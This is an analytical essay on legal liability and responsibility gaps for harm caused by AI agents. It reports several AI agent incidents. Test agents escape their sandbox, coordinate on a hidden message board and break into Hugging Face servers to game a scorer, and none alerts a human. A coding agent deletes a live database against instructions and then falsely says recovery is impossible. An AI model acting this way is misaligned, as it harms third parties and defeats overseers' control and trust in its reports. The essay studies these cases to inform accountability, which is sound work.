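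If no reasonable company would have expected this outcome, neither the wholesaler nor the competitor was negligent. The café chain would struggle to prove a defect, and the EU's Product Liability Directive does not cover a company's financial losses anyway. Blaming someone for an outcome nobody could have predicted or prevented would be unfair, but if nobody is blamed, the café chain bears a loss caused by technology that other companies chose to use for their own benefit.

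In *Responsibility Gaps*, a survey of the philosophical debate, Da Silva (2024) explains that a responsibility gap exists only where people have a strong intuition that somebody should answer for the harm. A storm leaves no such gap, because people accept that nobody is to blame for it. Da Silva discusses one test, from the philosopher Himmelreich, which asks whether a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible. A sales assistant who gave away the café chain's prices would have been responsible.

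### Matthias on machines that learn

The philosopher Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), gave the argument its best-known form. It has four steps:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose among alternatives.
2. The makers and operators of learning machines lose some of this control, because the machine's behaviour comes to depend on its own experience. Often nobody can supervise it either, because it acts too fast or has information that its operator lacks.
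3. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.
4. Some harms will therefore have no responsible person.

Matthias starts from how people assign responsibility for harm from ordinary products. Someone who burns down a house while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. A product's instructions, even unwritten ones, give users control by letting them know what to expect.

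In a second example, the operator lacks that control. A technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the cost. Matthias then imagines a vehicle that steers itself and learns from pictures of the ground it has crossed. If it falls into a hole, the operator can reply that no human command sent it there, and the programmer that the program was sound and the vehicle acted on experience it gathered on Mars.

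The second step fits today's agents only loosely. A language model normally doesn't change while it works on a task, so it isn't learning as Matthias described. But its prompt grows as it works, which has a similar effect because the agent's next action depends on what it has just read. The deployer still controls which actions are available, but no longer controls which one the agent chooses.

Matthias also sets a high standard for knowledge. Knowing that 97% of lifts perform almost perfectly, Matthias argues, is no guarantee against errors and so does not help decide who is responsible for one. This seems wrong for negligence, because a company that knows its agent makes a harmful mistake in 3% of tasks can decide whether to add an approval step, even if it cannot tell which tasks will go wrong.

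Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but notes that taxes and insurance already spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. So victims can still be compensated even if the argument about blame succeeds.

### Karnow's registry of software agents

In *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences* (1996), the lawyer Curtis Karnow predicted harm from interactions among software agents. Karnow imagined Alef, an air traffic control system made up of many agents. Aircraft manufacturers wrote some of them, pilots and airport staff wrote others, and Alef's own agents wrote more. Agents constantly joined and left. Alef might treat a new problem too much like an old one. For example, it might attribute an aircraft's sudden descent to fuel trouble when the cause was a near collision with another plane.

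Karnow argued that two legal tests would fail in such a case. A defendant is liable only for a type of harm that was reasonably foreseeable, and a general expectation that complicated software will go wrong is too vague to count. Courts also have to decide which causes of an accident justify making someone pay, a test called proximate cause. Karnow thought courts could not decide this if the agents involved kept changing their roles and code.

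Karnow accepted that engineers could forbid each failure once they knew about it, but argued that experience might come too late and that enough restrictions would make the system useless. Karnow conceded that this is a matter of degree, which weakens the argument, because an agent forbidden to send email after reading confidential prices can still do most office work.

Karnow's solution was the "Turing Registry". A developer would submit an agent for testing, and the registry would estimate its risk and quote a premium. Once the developer paid, the registry would add an encrypted certificate to the agent. Airlines, hotels and other businesses would admit only certified agents to their systems, so developers would have a reason to join. If a certified agent was involved in an accident, the registry would pay regardless of fault or proximate cause. A business could still sue a programmer who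 designed an agent to do damage.

The registry could set premiums without predicting what any single agent will do. The developer with 10,000 customers could expect two £1.5 million leaks a year, so a premium of £300 per agent, plus running costs, would cover its agents in an average year.

This calculation assumes that the agents fail independently, but thousands of them may run on the same model. If one faulty update caused 200 such losses in a week, the registry would owe £300 million, or 100 years of premiums. Karnow suggested that registries might limit what they pay for each agent, site or event. Such limits would keep a registry solvent, but some victims would be compensated for only part of their losses.

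Karnow also saw that the registry might not cover people outside the network, such as households that lose power because Alef diverted their electricity. An agent that rewrites itself may no longer match the code the registry tested, so Karnow proposed attaching the certificate to every message the agent sends. Karnow wanted higher premiums for more intelligent agents, and for those that can reach power grids or nuclear plants. An agent's access seems a better guide to its risk than its intelligence, because a brilliant agent that can only read files may do less harm than a simple one that can move money.

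### Replies to the gap argument

*There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (Tigard, 2020) rejects the idea that AI creates a special gap. As Da Silva describes it, the argument is that blame is only one way of holding people responsible, and other practices, such as demanding reasons, can deal with some of the apparent gaps. The café chain could ask the wholesaler why it used an agent, what it tested and what it will change. Da Silva replies that an explanation may not be enough if the victim needs redress. Even a full and honest explanation from the wholesaler would not replace the £200,000 contract.

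Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, asks when these gaps are supposed to arise. In one example, an engineer sends out a self-driving vehicle whose behaviour nobody can predict, without trying to reduce the risks, and it injures bystanders. The engineer is plainly to blame, even though they could not control the vehicle once it left. Any gap can therefore arise only when everyone took proper care, and Königs challenges believers in gaps to describe such cases.

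Königs also gives a good answer to the fear that gaps would encourage carelessness. Careless people can still be blamed, punished and sued for damages, so they still have reasons to be careful. Königs adds that it may be fair to make people pay for harm even if they do not deserve blame, but the café chain will get money only if the law requires a blameless company to pay.

A simpler reply is that somebody chose to use an unpredictable system and can answer for that choice. Porter's thesis on unforeseen harm from autonomous systems traces responsibility to the people who decided to delegate the task. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) similarly argue that when an agent deletes a company's live systems, calling it "autonomous" hides the decisions of the people who defined its permissions, designed its training and authorised its use. But they also think there is a real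 shortage of accountability, because no single party controls the whole chain, agents act faster than people can intervene, and the law was written for human decisions made one after another.

The reply about choice works well when the choice was a poor one, but a person can answer for a decision by showing that it was reasonable. If a driver maintains a car properly and a tyre bursts, few people would blame the driver for the crash, even though the driver chose to drive. The driver may still have to explain what happened, and the law may require insurance.

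| Position | Step of Matthias's argument that it denies | Is there a gap in blame? | Is there a gap in compensation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matthias | None | Yes | Yes, unless society spreads the cost |
| Karnow | None, though the argument rests on legal causation | Yes | Yes, unless a registry pays |
| Tigard | The conclusion, because people can be responsible in ways other than blame | No | Explanations alone would not fill one |
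| Königs | The first, where someone was careless | Perhaps, if everyone was careful | Not necessarily, because a blameless person may owe money |
| Using an agent is a choice | The first, because control over the decision to delegate is enough | Not if the decision was careless | Possibly, if the law requires proof of fault |

The evidence is stronger for a gap in compensation than for a gap in blame. People who agree that the wholesaler did nothing wrong can still disagree about whether it should pay.

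### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, have proposed a way to identify which agents fall into the gap. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) explains that they took the idea from medieval English animal law. Owners answered for their dogs, and the law regulated dangerous dogs more closely. People tolerated wild foxes but killed wolves, which were dangerous and beyond human control.

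The framework classifies an AI system by how dangerous it is and how "domesticated" it is, meaning how far it responds to a person or company that can be held accountable for it.

| Class | Danger | Accountable owner? | Example from Farrar | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | Low | Yes | New York City's chatbot, which told employers they could take a cut of workers' tips | The owner corrects mistakes and compensates victims |
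| Pit bull | High | Yes | A system that helps decide which emergency patients to treat first | Closer regulation, and the owner can be liable |
| Fox | Low | No | An open-source model that thousands of developers copy and change | Society mostly tolerates it, but a creator can be liable for malice or extreme carelessness |
| Wolf | High | No | Agents that earn money, write software and create more agents | Regulators may find nobody to hold accountable under existing law |

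In the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), Weinstock suggests giving agents something like a dog collar. A bank's website could refuse any agent that did not identify its owner, and a shop could let agents browse but not buy. Weinstock would rather give uncontrolled agents, the wolves of the title, reasons to follow human rules than hunt them down.

Suppose a software company lets a coding agent edit its code, run commands and change its live database. Asked to speed up a slow website, the agent deletes old records that customers still need. This agent belongs in the pit bull class, because it can do great harm and has an obvious owner. If the company had allowed the same model only to suggest changes, it would have been in the Pomeranian class. The company determined the agent's class by choosing its permissions, which supports the view that the deployer should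 answer for the harm.

The agent could also change class while it works. It might rent a server through the company's account and start a copy of itself there to run a long test. If the company goes out of business while the copy is still running, the copy has no owner. Weinstock says agents that people start and then forget are like stray dogs. A company that classified its agent only on the first day would miss this change, so a limit on renting servers or making copies may matter more than the original classification.

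"Domesticated" also combines the question of whether anyone can control the agent with the separate question of whether anyone can be made to answer for it. Farrar presents the break-in at Hugging Face as one version of the wolf scenario. OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but it was clear whose they were, and California was able to sue.

Under this framework, most office agents are Pomeranians or pit bulls, so the gap is much smaller than Matthias feared. But even when an agent has an identifiable owner, that owner may not have to pay if they were careful. The café chain, for example, could go uncompensated even though both agents in its case had owners.

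### Compulsory insurance

Car insurance is the obvious model for paying victims. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025), a report on US liability law and insurance, recommends compulsory insurance for certain kinds of AI and strict liability for some of the harm. It forecasts a growing market for insuring AI agents.

The recommendations for strict liability and compulsory insurance depend on each other. Ordinary liability insurance pays only when the policyholder is legally liable, so compulsory insurance alone would give the café chain nothing if the wholesaler was not negligent. Under strict liability, the wholesaler would owe the money and its insurer would pay. Alternatively, a policy could pay victims directly whenever an agent caused a listed kind of harm, much as Karnow's registry would.

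Businesses cannot assume that their existing insurance policies cover agents. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI, written by the insurance data company Verisk, to general liability policies. An insurer that adds a broad exclusion could refuse a claim over an email that an agent wrote. Compulsory insurance would therefore also need rules on what policies must cover, or companies could comply by buying policies that exclude the main risk.

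### Compensation funds

A fund could pay victims out of a charge on every agent in use. Workers' compensation already pays people injured at work whether or not their employer was careless. Of these remedies, a fund is the best for harm caused by an agent whose owner can't be traced, because it could still pay the victim.

A flat charge gives companies little reason to be careful. If 10,000 deployers each pay £400 a year, one that installs an approval step pays the same as one that doesn't. The fund could charge more for agents with wider access and recover its payouts from companies that were careless.

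A fund that ignores fault would also have to decide which losses to cover. The café chain lost a contract because an agent revealed its prices. Another company might lose one because a competitor's agent wrote a better bid. Both losses came from an agent's actions, but only the first looks like an injury. Fault normally helps courts draw this line, so the fund would need a precise list of the harms it covers. Deaths, injuries and deleted data would be easier to list than lost business.

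### Legal personhood and "electronic persons"

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots a new legal status as "electronic persons" responsible for compensating the damage they caused. *Philosophical reflections on AI responsibility*, from the German research institute bidt, rejects this idea and connects it to the responsibility gap. If nobody can establish which researcher, programmer or operator made a mistake, holding the machine liable may seem natural.

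The Commission did not propose such a status, and in October 2020 Parliament itself said that AI systems did not need legal personality. It reasoned that the harm they cause nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. Porter makes the same reply to the gap argument.

Legal personhood also does not give an agent the money to pay a victim. Somebody has to provide assets or insurance, and an owner might prefer to provide very little. Owners can already limit what victims recover by using companies. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (New York, 1966), a man hit by a taxi alleged that its owner had divided the business among ten companies, each with two taxis and the minimum insurance. A wholesaler could do the same by placing each risky agent in its own legal person with £1,000 in the bank.

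In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach proposes a registry for AI agents. Basic registration would give an agent a unique identifier. Higher tiers would add legal protections, including limited liability, to encourage owners to register. As a safeguard, courts could set limited liability aside in some cases and hold the people behind the agent liable, as they sometimes do with companies. If the law also required each registered agent to carry enough insurance, victims would be paid, but payment would depend mainly on the insurance requirement, which could apply just as well to the owner.

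Legal personhood adds more when an AI agent has no owner. Weinstock suggests thinking of it as incorporation, which would let a court hear claims against an agent that nobody controls. If the agent had earned money, a victim could claim some of it. The court would still need a way to seize the money, for example through a bank that held the agent's account.

Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* objects to designing a complete scheme in advance because nobody can anticipate all the complications. It proposes that courts adapt agency law, the law on people who act for others, as cases arise. Kolt (2026) also starts from agency law but warns that its usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work well on agents that act very fast, on a huge scale and for reasons people cannot interpret. Courts also cannot adapt the law for a victim who has nobody to sue.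 A fund limited to serious harm from untraceable agents would help those victims while leaving courts to work out the rules for everyone else.

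## Was the harm foreseeable?

The café chain went uncompensated because no reasonable company would have expected one agent to work out its prices from the order of another agent's searches. The wholesaler might try the same defence over the sales report, since nobody there expected the agent to email negotiated prices to a competitor's consultant. But negligence doesn't usually require that the exact sequence of events was foreseeable, only that a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen harm of that kind. A lot therefore depends on how broadly a court describes the kind of harm.

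### A lamp, a vat and a sales report

In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers left an open manhole under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went in to explore, a lamp fell into the hole, and an explosion badly burned one of them. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held the Post Office liable even though the explosion was unforeseeable, because anyone could have foreseen that a lamp might burn a child.

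The Court of Appeal was stricter in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964). A worker knocked a cover into a vat of molten chemicals. A splash was foreseeable, but no splash hurt anyone. A minute or two later the heat set off a reaction in the cover that nobody knew was possible, and the liquid erupted over a man standing nearby. His employer won because the court treated an eruption as a different kind of accident from a splash. If the court had asked only whether hot liquid might burn someone, the man would probably have won.

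The wholesaler's case could go either way for the same reason. Nobody could have predicted that the agent would compare these customers' prices with these rivals' prices and send the result to this consultant. At the most general level, anyone who has used agents knows that they sometimes exceed their task, but that covers everything from an unwanted paragraph to a break-in at a competitor. Karnow dismissed such general expectations as too vague.

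A description between these extremes is that an agent with access to confidential prices and outside email might send the prices to the wrong person. This seems about right, because a careful company can use it to decide what to guard against without having to predict each step. Described this way, the wholesaler's leak was foreseeable. Even the café chain's loss looks less surprising, since engineers already know that a web search can pass information to outsiders.

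### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that the instructions clearly told each agent to use only the specified flaw.

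This was impossible for many of the programs, though the test's designers had not intended that. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other.

Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. From 8 July, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board inside OpenAI's systems. Agents also got onto the internet, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, they ran code on 41 of its servers between 11 and 13 July, gained access to some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories.

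In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had been trying to obtain the test's solutions. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

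Many agents recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. A few refused to take part, but over 90% of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that tried to alert a human.

The figures on motive are rough. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and over a thousand very long records to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They did not have time to check the classification of motives in detail. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, but the investigators stated that the report discloses any removal important to their conclusions.

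The disagreement about motive probably matters little for foreseeability. The agents broke into another company's computers to cheat on a test, whether they were trying to get the answers or the scorer's code.

### What OpenAI knew before the attack

OpenAI built the models, ran the agents and set their task, so it was developer, deployer and user at once. It could not blame a customer's careless settings. Its technical report gives this sequence of events:

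- In late May, agents reached the internet despite OpenAI's restrictions. An internal team noticed forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board.
- On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator control of an internal server that supplied them with software.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents that were using the server as a message board and a route into the network. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.
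- On 4 July, heavy activity by agents put the server out of action. The next day responders found that agents had taken control of it, and began to fix the weaknesses they knew about.
- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. The break-in at Hugging Face began four days later.

The technical report also says that in May, agents doing unrelated work used Hugging Face login details that other people had accidentally exposed. It is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI knew this before July.

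| Description of the harm | Reason to expect it before 11 July | Foreseeable? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents use particular unknown flaws to enter Hugging Face's servers | None, since nobody knew of the flaws | No |
| Agents break into an outside company that might hold information about the test | The use of exposed Hugging Face logins in May, if staff knew about it | Arguable |
| Agents stuck on a task escape their restrictions and misuse computers they have no permission to use | The internet access in May, the alert on 27 June and the takeover discovered on 5 July | Probably |
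| A powerful AI system does something harmful | General warnings about AI | Yes, but too vague to guide anyone |

The third description seems the right one, because OpenAI could have used it to decide what to guard against. OpenAI's two best points are that it had tested the restricted environment and that the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws. These points explain why the method was surprising, but they do little to show that this kind of harm was unforeseeable, because agents had already escaped by one unexpected method in May and gained control of a server by another in June.

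OpenAI also says the leaders handling the July response did not know how significant the message board was. This might affect how much blame those leaders deserve, but it is a weaker defence for the company. Courts often treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work, and a reasonable company would probably have passed on the reports from May and June.

On 26 August, OpenAI wrote in its technical report that early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, and in its public summary that they "should have", which is closer to an admission of fault. Both accounts include the phrase "with the benefit of hindsight", but a court has to set hindsight aside when it decides what was foreseeable. The alert on 27 June is therefore better evidence than either statement, because staff saw it at the time and decided what to do about it.

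Some experts did not expect the attack. One of the outside investigators later wrote an essay for Planned Obsolescence titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. This is some evidence that OpenAI could not have foreseen the harm, since people who study AI risk are more likely than most to have predicted it. But the legal standard is what a reasonable company with OpenAI's information would have foreseen, and outsiders had not seen the alerts.

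### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI's reports support much of the second allegation, but a court would have to decide whether the attack was legally foreseeable.

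The state claims that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance, meaning conduct that unreasonably interferes with the safety or rights of the community. It also claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about its safeguards. According to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, the state wants the court to stop the unfair practices, restore money that people and organisations lost, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, adds that the Attorney General also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices.

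Neither claim is for negligence, so the court could rule on what OpenAI told the public, or on whether its testing endangers people now, without deciding how precisely the company should have foreseen the attack. A negligence suit by a company in Hugging Face's position would raise that question more directly, and AB 316 would still let OpenAI argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

The state also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The introduction to the complaint doesn't say when these incidents happened. They would have warned staff about the July attack only if staff noticed them before it. Some may have happened later, or been discovered only when investigators searched old records after the attack.

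OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to the reports it had published, the organisations it had notified and the safeguards it had strengthened. The remark about other labs may help with public opinion, but it is risky on foreseeability, because if every lab had identified the danger, OpenAI should have expected it. Much again depends on when the labs identified it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed hacks by their own models only in the weeks after the attack.

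### A coding agent deletes a live database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. Lemkin had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then reported that the data was impossible to restore, but Lemkin recovered it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, said publicly that such a deletion should never be possible, and announced that Replit would separate development databases from live ones.

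An agent that can change live data may destroy it, and a written instruction may not stop the agent. Anyone who knew both facts could have foreseen this kind of harm, though nobody could have predicted which command the agent would run or when. Each party knew a different part of these facts.

Replit, which developed the agent, knew that its product let the agent change a live database, and could see failures across many customers. Lemkin was both deployer and user, and had already complained that the agent ignored instructions and made up data. Lemkin could therefore also have foreseen that it might do so again, although a customer may reasonably assume that a commercial product has some protection against deleting everything. The company that trained the underlying model would have known that models sometimes disregard instructions, but not that this database was live or lacked such protection.

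Replit therefore had the best reason to expect the harm. If Lemkin had instead been an employee of a large company that had connected the agent to its own database, the company would have known most about the danger and the employee perhaps very little. The party best able to foresee the harm may be the developer or the deployer, depending on who knew what the agent could reach and how it had behaved before.

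Now that a coding agent has deleted Lemkin's live data, a company that gives an agent the power to do the same will struggle to argue that it could not have expected the harm.

### Does a published failure rate make the next failure foreseeable?

Researchers have begun to measure how often agents break rules to reach a goal. The nonprofit METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* two months before the attack on Hugging Face. On test tasks requiring eight hours or more, at least 16% of agents' successful runs involved cheating. METR also analysed 44 incidents of misbehaviour and found deception in about 25.

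The 16% is the share of successes that involved cheating, not the chance that an agent will cheat on its next task. Suppose 100 agents attempt a task, 25 succeed, and 4 of those 25 cheat. Cheating then occurs in 16% of successes but, if none of the failed agents cheat, in only 4% of attempts.

The share of agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face also varies widely depending on which agents one counts. Over 90% of those that had been on the message board for several hours joined, as did about 58% of all those that used the board (700 out of 1,200). But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so probably a few per cent of all agents joined. The agents also influenced each other, so the 700 participants are weaker evidence of how a single agent would act alone than 700 independent decisions would be.

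Rates also depend on how a company sets up its agents. After the attack, OpenAI measured how often a model tries to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym. It found that the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the standing instructions and surrounding software of the public version of ChatGPT. A wholesaler using the public version could fairly object to a rate measured without those instructions and software. OpenAI could not rely on the lower rate in July, because it had run the test without those protections.

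Even an accurate low rate of broken rules has different implications for a deployer and a developer, because the developer's customers together run far more tasks. In this invented example, each deployer gives its agent 200 tasks a year, and the developer has 10,000 such customers. If the tasks are independent and the chance of a broken rule on each is p, the chance that a deployer sees at least one in a year is 1 − (1 − p)²⁰⁰.

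| Chance of a broken rule per task | Chance that one deployer sees at least one in a year | Number the developer can expect across all customers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 87% | 20,000 |
| 0.1% | 18% | 2,000 |
| 0.01% | 2% | 200 |

At the lowest rate, a careful deployer could easily go for years without seeing a rule broken and be surprised by the first case. The developer can expect about four a week across its customers, so it can foresee the kind of failure even though it cannot tell which customer will be next.

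A published rate does not settle a negligence case. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit a woman standing in the road outside the ground. Players had hit balls out of the ground about six times in 30 years, so the club could foresee that it would happen again. The House of Lords still found for the club, because the chance of injuring anyone was so small that a reasonable club could ignore it. A deployer could likewise admit that its agent might break a rule but argue that the danger was too small to justify another precaution. That argument would be reasonable for an agent that sometimes exceeds a word limit but poor for one that can delete a live database.

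The rate also has to measure a relevant kind of failure. Shopping agents' record of overspending makes another overpriced order foreseeable, but it is little evidence of whether the same agent will reveal a customer's address. METR's finding is closer to what happened at Hugging Face, because agents cheated on hard tests in both cases. The finding gave OpenAI reason to expect cheating, and the events of May and June gave it reason to think the cheating might spread beyond the test.

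### Rulings and incident records

A ruling on how broadly to describe the harm would help settle this disagreement. If courts follow *Hughes*, most leaks, deletions and unwanted purchases by agents will probably count as foreseeable, and existing negligence law can deal with them. If they follow *Doughty*, defendants will win more often by pointing to an unusual sequence of steps. Agents routinely produce such sequences, so more victims would go without compensation. That would strengthen the case for strict liability, under which foreseeability matters less.

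The other is a record of earlier incidents. California announced a formal investigation in August. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes the subpoena that followed at the end of September. In the lawsuit, the state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. Pennsylvania has joined a coalition of 15 states demanding more openness from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

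METR has proposed that investigators of such incidents establish which models were involved, under what conditions, which safeguards were active, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour (The Decoder, *METR urges independent root cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior*). To judge foreseeability, investigators should also establish when staff first noticed each incident and whom they told.

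Companies have a reason to keep incident records private, because each incident they disclose makes the next one harder to call unforeseeable. Wijk and colleagues knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators in future, and they acknowledge that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. Ignorance is not a complete defence, since a court can also consider what a company should have found out. But proving that is harder without the company's records, so a duty to report serious incidents would be fairer than relying on companies to report them voluntarily. It would also give deployers information they cannot get from their own few hundred tasks a year.

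## Could rules checked at every step have prevented the harm?

Even if the wholesaler could have foreseen the leak, it was negligent only if it left out a precaution that a reasonable company would have taken. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a US appeals court expressed this test as an inequality, B < P × L. Leaving out a precaution is careless if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Showing that competitors left it out too is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the same court held the owners of two tugs liable for barges that sank in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, even though most tug companies did not supply them.

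Much of the burden of a control on an agent is the useful work it stops the agent from doing. Judging a control fairly therefore requires knowing both how much harm it prevents and how much useful work it blocks.

### Limits on what the agent can reach

The simplest controls limit the damage an agent can do, no matter which actions it takes, so nobody has to predict those actions. One is to keep test systems separate from live ones. If Lemkin's coding agent had been able to reach only a test database, it could have deleted only test data.

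Operators can also give the agent a login that expires soon after the task should end, so that an agent that misbehaves next week, or a stranger who finds the password, cannot use it. In *Intent-Governed Loops for Accountable Agentic AI*, Haryanto proposes that the agent's authority expire too. A responsible person would write each mandate, such as permission to recommend spending as long as the company has enough cash for six months. The mandate would have an end date and name the person responsible for anything outside it, which would settle in advance who answers for an exception. The design is untested.

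A spending limit caps the loss from a bad order. With a limit of £500 per order, the wholesaler's agent could not have bought 10,000 rolls of tape for £8,000 at once. It could still have placed 16 orders of £500, so the company also needs a limit on the total. To apply that limit, a program has to keep a record of what the agent has already spent.

Companies can also make actions reversible, for example by moving deleted files to a recycle bin or choosing suppliers that accept cancellations. This works well for deletions and purchases but badly for leaks. The wholesaler could hold outgoing email for half an hour, but it could not undo the leak once the consultant had read the prices.

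The wholesaler could probably have prevented its leak with a limit of this kind. The report needed sales by customer, so the agent could have worked from a copy of the records without the negotiated prices. It also had no obvious need for the finance database. Removing both would have taken little effort, and nobody would have had to foresee that the agent would start analyzing profit margins. On these facts, leaving the access in place looks careless.

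Some tasks need both confidential data and a way to send messages. If the sales manager had asked the agent to send a price analysis to the company's outside accountants, removing either would have made the task impossible. Limits can also fail. OpenAI restricted its agents' access to the internet, but they got out through flaws nobody knew about.

### A score for each proposed action

Kaptein and colleagues propose a general form for rules that take earlier steps into account. A program called a policy engine receives each action before the agent carries it out, and applies a set of policies to it. Each policy, numbered j, is a function:

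π_j(A, P_i, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

The four inputs are:

- A, the agent, with registered details such as its purpose and owner
- P_i, the path so far, made up of the first i steps
- s\*, the proposed next action and its input, but not its output, which does not exist yet
- Σ, a shared record covering all the company's agents, such as which of them have read which kinds of data

The function should return the probability that the action would break the policy. It has to be deterministic so that an auditor with the same inputs can reproduce the result.

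Many policies need only some of these inputs. Ordinary access control, such as a list of allowed tools, is the special case that doesn't depend on the path, the content of the action or the shared record. The information barrier between a bank's two agents needs the shared record, because a breach can't be detected from either agent's path alone.

An instruction in the prompt is not a policy in this sense, because nothing enforces it. In tests for *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), an agent that had not received a company's policy broke it in over 98% of the cases designed to provoke a violation. With the policy in its prompt, the agent still broke it in 13% to 15% of those cases.

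The engine combines the policies' results into one score, v, for the proposed action:

v = 1 − ∏(1 − π_j)

The symbol ∏ means that the engine multiplies the values of (1 − π_j) for all the policies. Suppose the wholesaler rates its data from 0 to 4 for sensitivity, and negotiated prices rate 3. One policy in the paper scores any message to an outsider by the most sensitive data the agent has read so far, which gives 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. Another gives a higher score as the path gets longer. If the company allows 50 steps and the agent has completed 10, the score is 10 ÷ 50 = 0.2. The combined score is 1 − (0.25 × 0.8) = 0.8.

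| Proposed action | Steps completed | Data policy | Length policy | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: tell the outside list that the report is coming | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Friday: email the report to the list | 10 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Friday: email the list the date of the next report | 11 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.81 |
| Friday: save a copy in an internal folder | 12 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

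The company decides which scores make the engine let an action through, pause the run (for example, to ask for a person's approval) or stop the task. If the wholesaler blocked every action scoring above 0.7, Monday's email would go out but Friday's report would not. The engine would also block the harmless note about the next report, because this data policy doesn't depend on what the message contains.

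Kaptein and colleagues suggest that compliance staff could write such rules without coding, by choosing templates from a library and filling in the details.

### Two problems with the scores

The formula for v gives the probability of breaking at least one policy only if the policies are independent. For Friday's report, the true probability could range from 0.75, if every case that broke the length policy also broke the data policy, to 0.95, if no case broke both. The error grows with the number of policies. If ten policies each return 0.2 because of the same underlying fact, the true probability may be 0.2, but the formula gives 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89.

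The engine might then block an action that no single policy would have blocked. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge this danger and say that companies lack tools to manage it. A partial remedy would be to group policies that respond to the same fact and count only the highest score in each group.

The other problem is how the framework measures a company's total risk. The company tries to get as much useful work as possible from its agents while keeping the expected sum of their final scores within a budget. A task's final score is the score at its last step. Suppose the wholesaler had set its blocking threshold at 0.9, so that the report went out. The last step was saving an internal copy, so the run would count as 0.24 even though it leaked the prices. If the engine had stopped the run at the email, the run would have counted as 0.8, so preventing the leak would have added more to the company's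 measured risk than allowing it.

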